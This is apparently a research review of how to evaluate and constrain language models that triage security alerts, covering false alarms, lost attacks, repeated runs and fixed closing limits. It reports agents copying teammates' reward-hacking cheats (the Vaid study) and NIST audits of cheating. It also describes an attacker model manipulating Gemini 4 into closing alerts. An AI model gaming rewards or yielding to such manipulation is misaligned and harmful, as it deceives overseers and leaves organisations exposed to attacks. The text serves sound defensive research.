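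Teams also need to be careful when they reuse attempts as examples. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. On a new problem with no examples in view, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had not. A team that gives its agents a shared record of past attempts should remove the cheats, because some agents will copy them even if they are labelled as rejected.

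### Attacks found within ten false alarms a day

Most of these failures don't show up in the average reward, so a trained model needs other tests. Canale ranks alerts by their score and measures the share of attacks found before false alarms exceed ten a day. A set of signatures for known bad behaviour found 73% of the attacks in the simulator but raised 4,640 false alarms a day, and it found no attacks within the limit of ten.

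The measure slightly overstates performance because it uses the test labels to choose the best cut-off for each method, whereas a SOC has to choose its cut-off in advance. When Canale set the cut-offs on three simulated companies and applied them to seven others, the best methods found nearly the same share of attacks but raised more than ten false alarms a day at two to four of the seven.

Ghifiardi and Rachman limit the share of escalated alerts that may be harmless, and their results depend on whether the test counts groups of alerts or individual alerts. Their 74,909 test alerts contained only 503 different combinations of the features they used, so they ranked groups of alerts with the same features. They used reinforcement learning to train a small neural network, not a language model, and it escalated no harmless alerts in its top 32 groups in any of five training runs. But 50.3% of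 the 10,487 individual alerts it scored highest were harmless, which is the same share as in the whole test set and no better than choosing alerts at random.

Analysts open individual alerts, so the result for groups is weak evidence that the policy would save them time. The researchers argue that individual alerts are the wrong measure because they did not train the policy directly on the verdicts. A limit on harmless escalations also does not limit missed threats. The test period contained 37,205 threats, so even a perfect selection of 10,487 alerts would have left 72% of the threats unescalated.

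### Closed alerts and lost attacks

An attack often raises several alerts, and closing one of them does no harm if an analyst sees another. Canale therefore counts an attack as lost only when the model has closed every alert the attack raised.

When Flash-Lite judged every alert from a simple detection method, it removed about 90% of the false alarms. But it also closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack, which removed 17 of the 39 detected attacks from the analysts' queue. When Gemini 4 judged the alerts, it removed 12 attacks from the queue.

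The result was very different in Canale's complete pipeline, where better detection methods link evidence about related accounts and machines before it reaches a model. Gemini 4 closed 109 of the 395 attack alerts it judged, but every detected attack kept at least one alert. Judging the pipeline by the number of closed alerts would have made it look much more dangerous than it was. The training reward has the same fault, since it subtracts 1 for closing an attack alert even if the attack has other alerts left. A developer could instead present all the alerts from a period together and apply the penalty only when an attack has no alert left.

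### Unfamiliar attacks, later months and other companies

The complete pipeline detected 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types that Canale had used to tune its detection rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks (17%) of the ten other types. The gap arose because the tuned rules raised no usable alert for most unfamiliar attacks. The language model did not cause it, as using Gemini 4 changed neither number. Testing only the triage model, which never received those attacks, or testing only on familiar types would have missed this failure.

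Testing a model on later data shows whether it has learned temporary patterns. The test should check the chosen threshold as well as the ranking. One of Canale's malware classifiers ranked programs almost perfectly for 11 months after its training period, but in one of those months a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless programs flagged 0.62%. The precision of CrowdStrike's automatic closures similarly fell within weeks.

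Results may also fail to carry over to another organisation. Ghifiardi and Rachman tested two anomaly detectors from the telecommunications company at a government health agency without retraining them. Of the alerts the detectors selected there, 61% and 63% were threats, lower than the 66% among all the agency's alerts. The agency's software did not record several of the fields in the company's data, so the researchers used rough substitutes. The test therefore shows mainly that a triage system depends on its data format.

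### Repeated runs and expert audits

A single training run can be misleading. The three GRPO runs with the original reward closed 57%, 67% and 86% of held-out attack alerts, although they differed only in the order of the alerts and the random sampling. The encouraging result with all attack types, a drop from 27% to 16%, was not repeated.

The complete pipeline also needed repeat tests. At the first three simulated companies, Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. Canale then generated three more companies after fixing the design, and Gemini 4 lost four of 23 there.

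Experts should also read attempts that earned a high reward, because training reinforces them. For triage, they can check whether the cited events support the verdict and whether the model used a field that would not exist in real work. A small sample can reveal a common problem. If the model cheats in 5% of rewarded attempts, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them.

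Software can search many more attempts than people can, but people have to confirm what it finds. NIST had people check every case of successful cheating that its tool detected in past tests, and acknowledges that the tool may have missed others. Missed cases may partly explain why earlier audits found so little cheating. According to Kouremetis, NIST had found it in only 0.3% of the records from one set of security tasks. People could estimate how many cases the software misses by reviewing a random sample of the attempts it did not flag.

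Expert reviewers also need a shared definition of the right answer. Ghifiardi and Rachman had four analysts review 6,002 alerts without knowing how the researchers had selected them. On alerts from the ordinary queue, which no model had filtered, the analysts agreed no more than chance would predict (kappa = −0.02).

### Fixed limits on what a model may close

Canale concludes that a language model should not filter alerts on its own. In the complete pipeline, fixed rules first send rare and severe signals, such as a program escaping from its isolated environment, straight to analysts, along with any alert that has a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model classifies the rest, and it can close an alert only by answering "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

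At the first three simulated companies, the detection stage found 127 of 209 attacks. The rules sent 102 of these to analysts whatever the model answered, which left 25 that depended on its verdict:

| Model at the end of the pipeline | Attacks lost, of 25 | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17.8 |
| Gemini 4 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Small model, one epoch of imitation | 15 | 2.2 |
| Small model, one epoch and GRPO | 4 | 7.5 |
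| Small model, two epochs of imitation | 0 | 10.2 |

Here GRPO reduced the number of lost attacks, as it had reduced wrongful closures when training covered every attack type. A limit also should not rely on a model's stated confidence, because the small models always stated 0.9 and the confidence rule never stopped them. Only the rules based on risk and severity kept any attacks from being lost.

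With Gemini 4, removing the limits on closing would have reduced false alarms to 3.3 a day, or about 11 fewer over the four and a half days that counted, but the model would have missed four more attacks. In a real company, where attacks are much rarer than in the simulator, the limits would add far more false alarms for each extra attack caught.

The rules also make it harder for an attacker to manipulate the model into closing a case. In another test of the pipeline, the attacking model got Gemini 4 to close an alert in two of seven attacks. In both, another alert remained that contained no text the attacker could change. Seven attacks are too few to show how often this protection would work.

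Fixed rules have the weaknesses of the detection methods that supply their risk scores. They can't protect an attack that raises no alert, and they may give too little protection to an unfamiliar attack that does. At the three later companies, Gemini 4 lost two of the 16 detected attacks of unfamiliar types and two of the 112 of familiar types. The numbers are small, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if unfamiliar attacks receive lower risk scores or look more harmless to the model.

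Canale suggests another rule for this case, against automatically closing alerts that contain kinds of signal absent from the model's training data. Nobody has tested it yet. It would send analysts more harmless alerts, such as the first ones from newly installed software, especially if the company often changes its systems.
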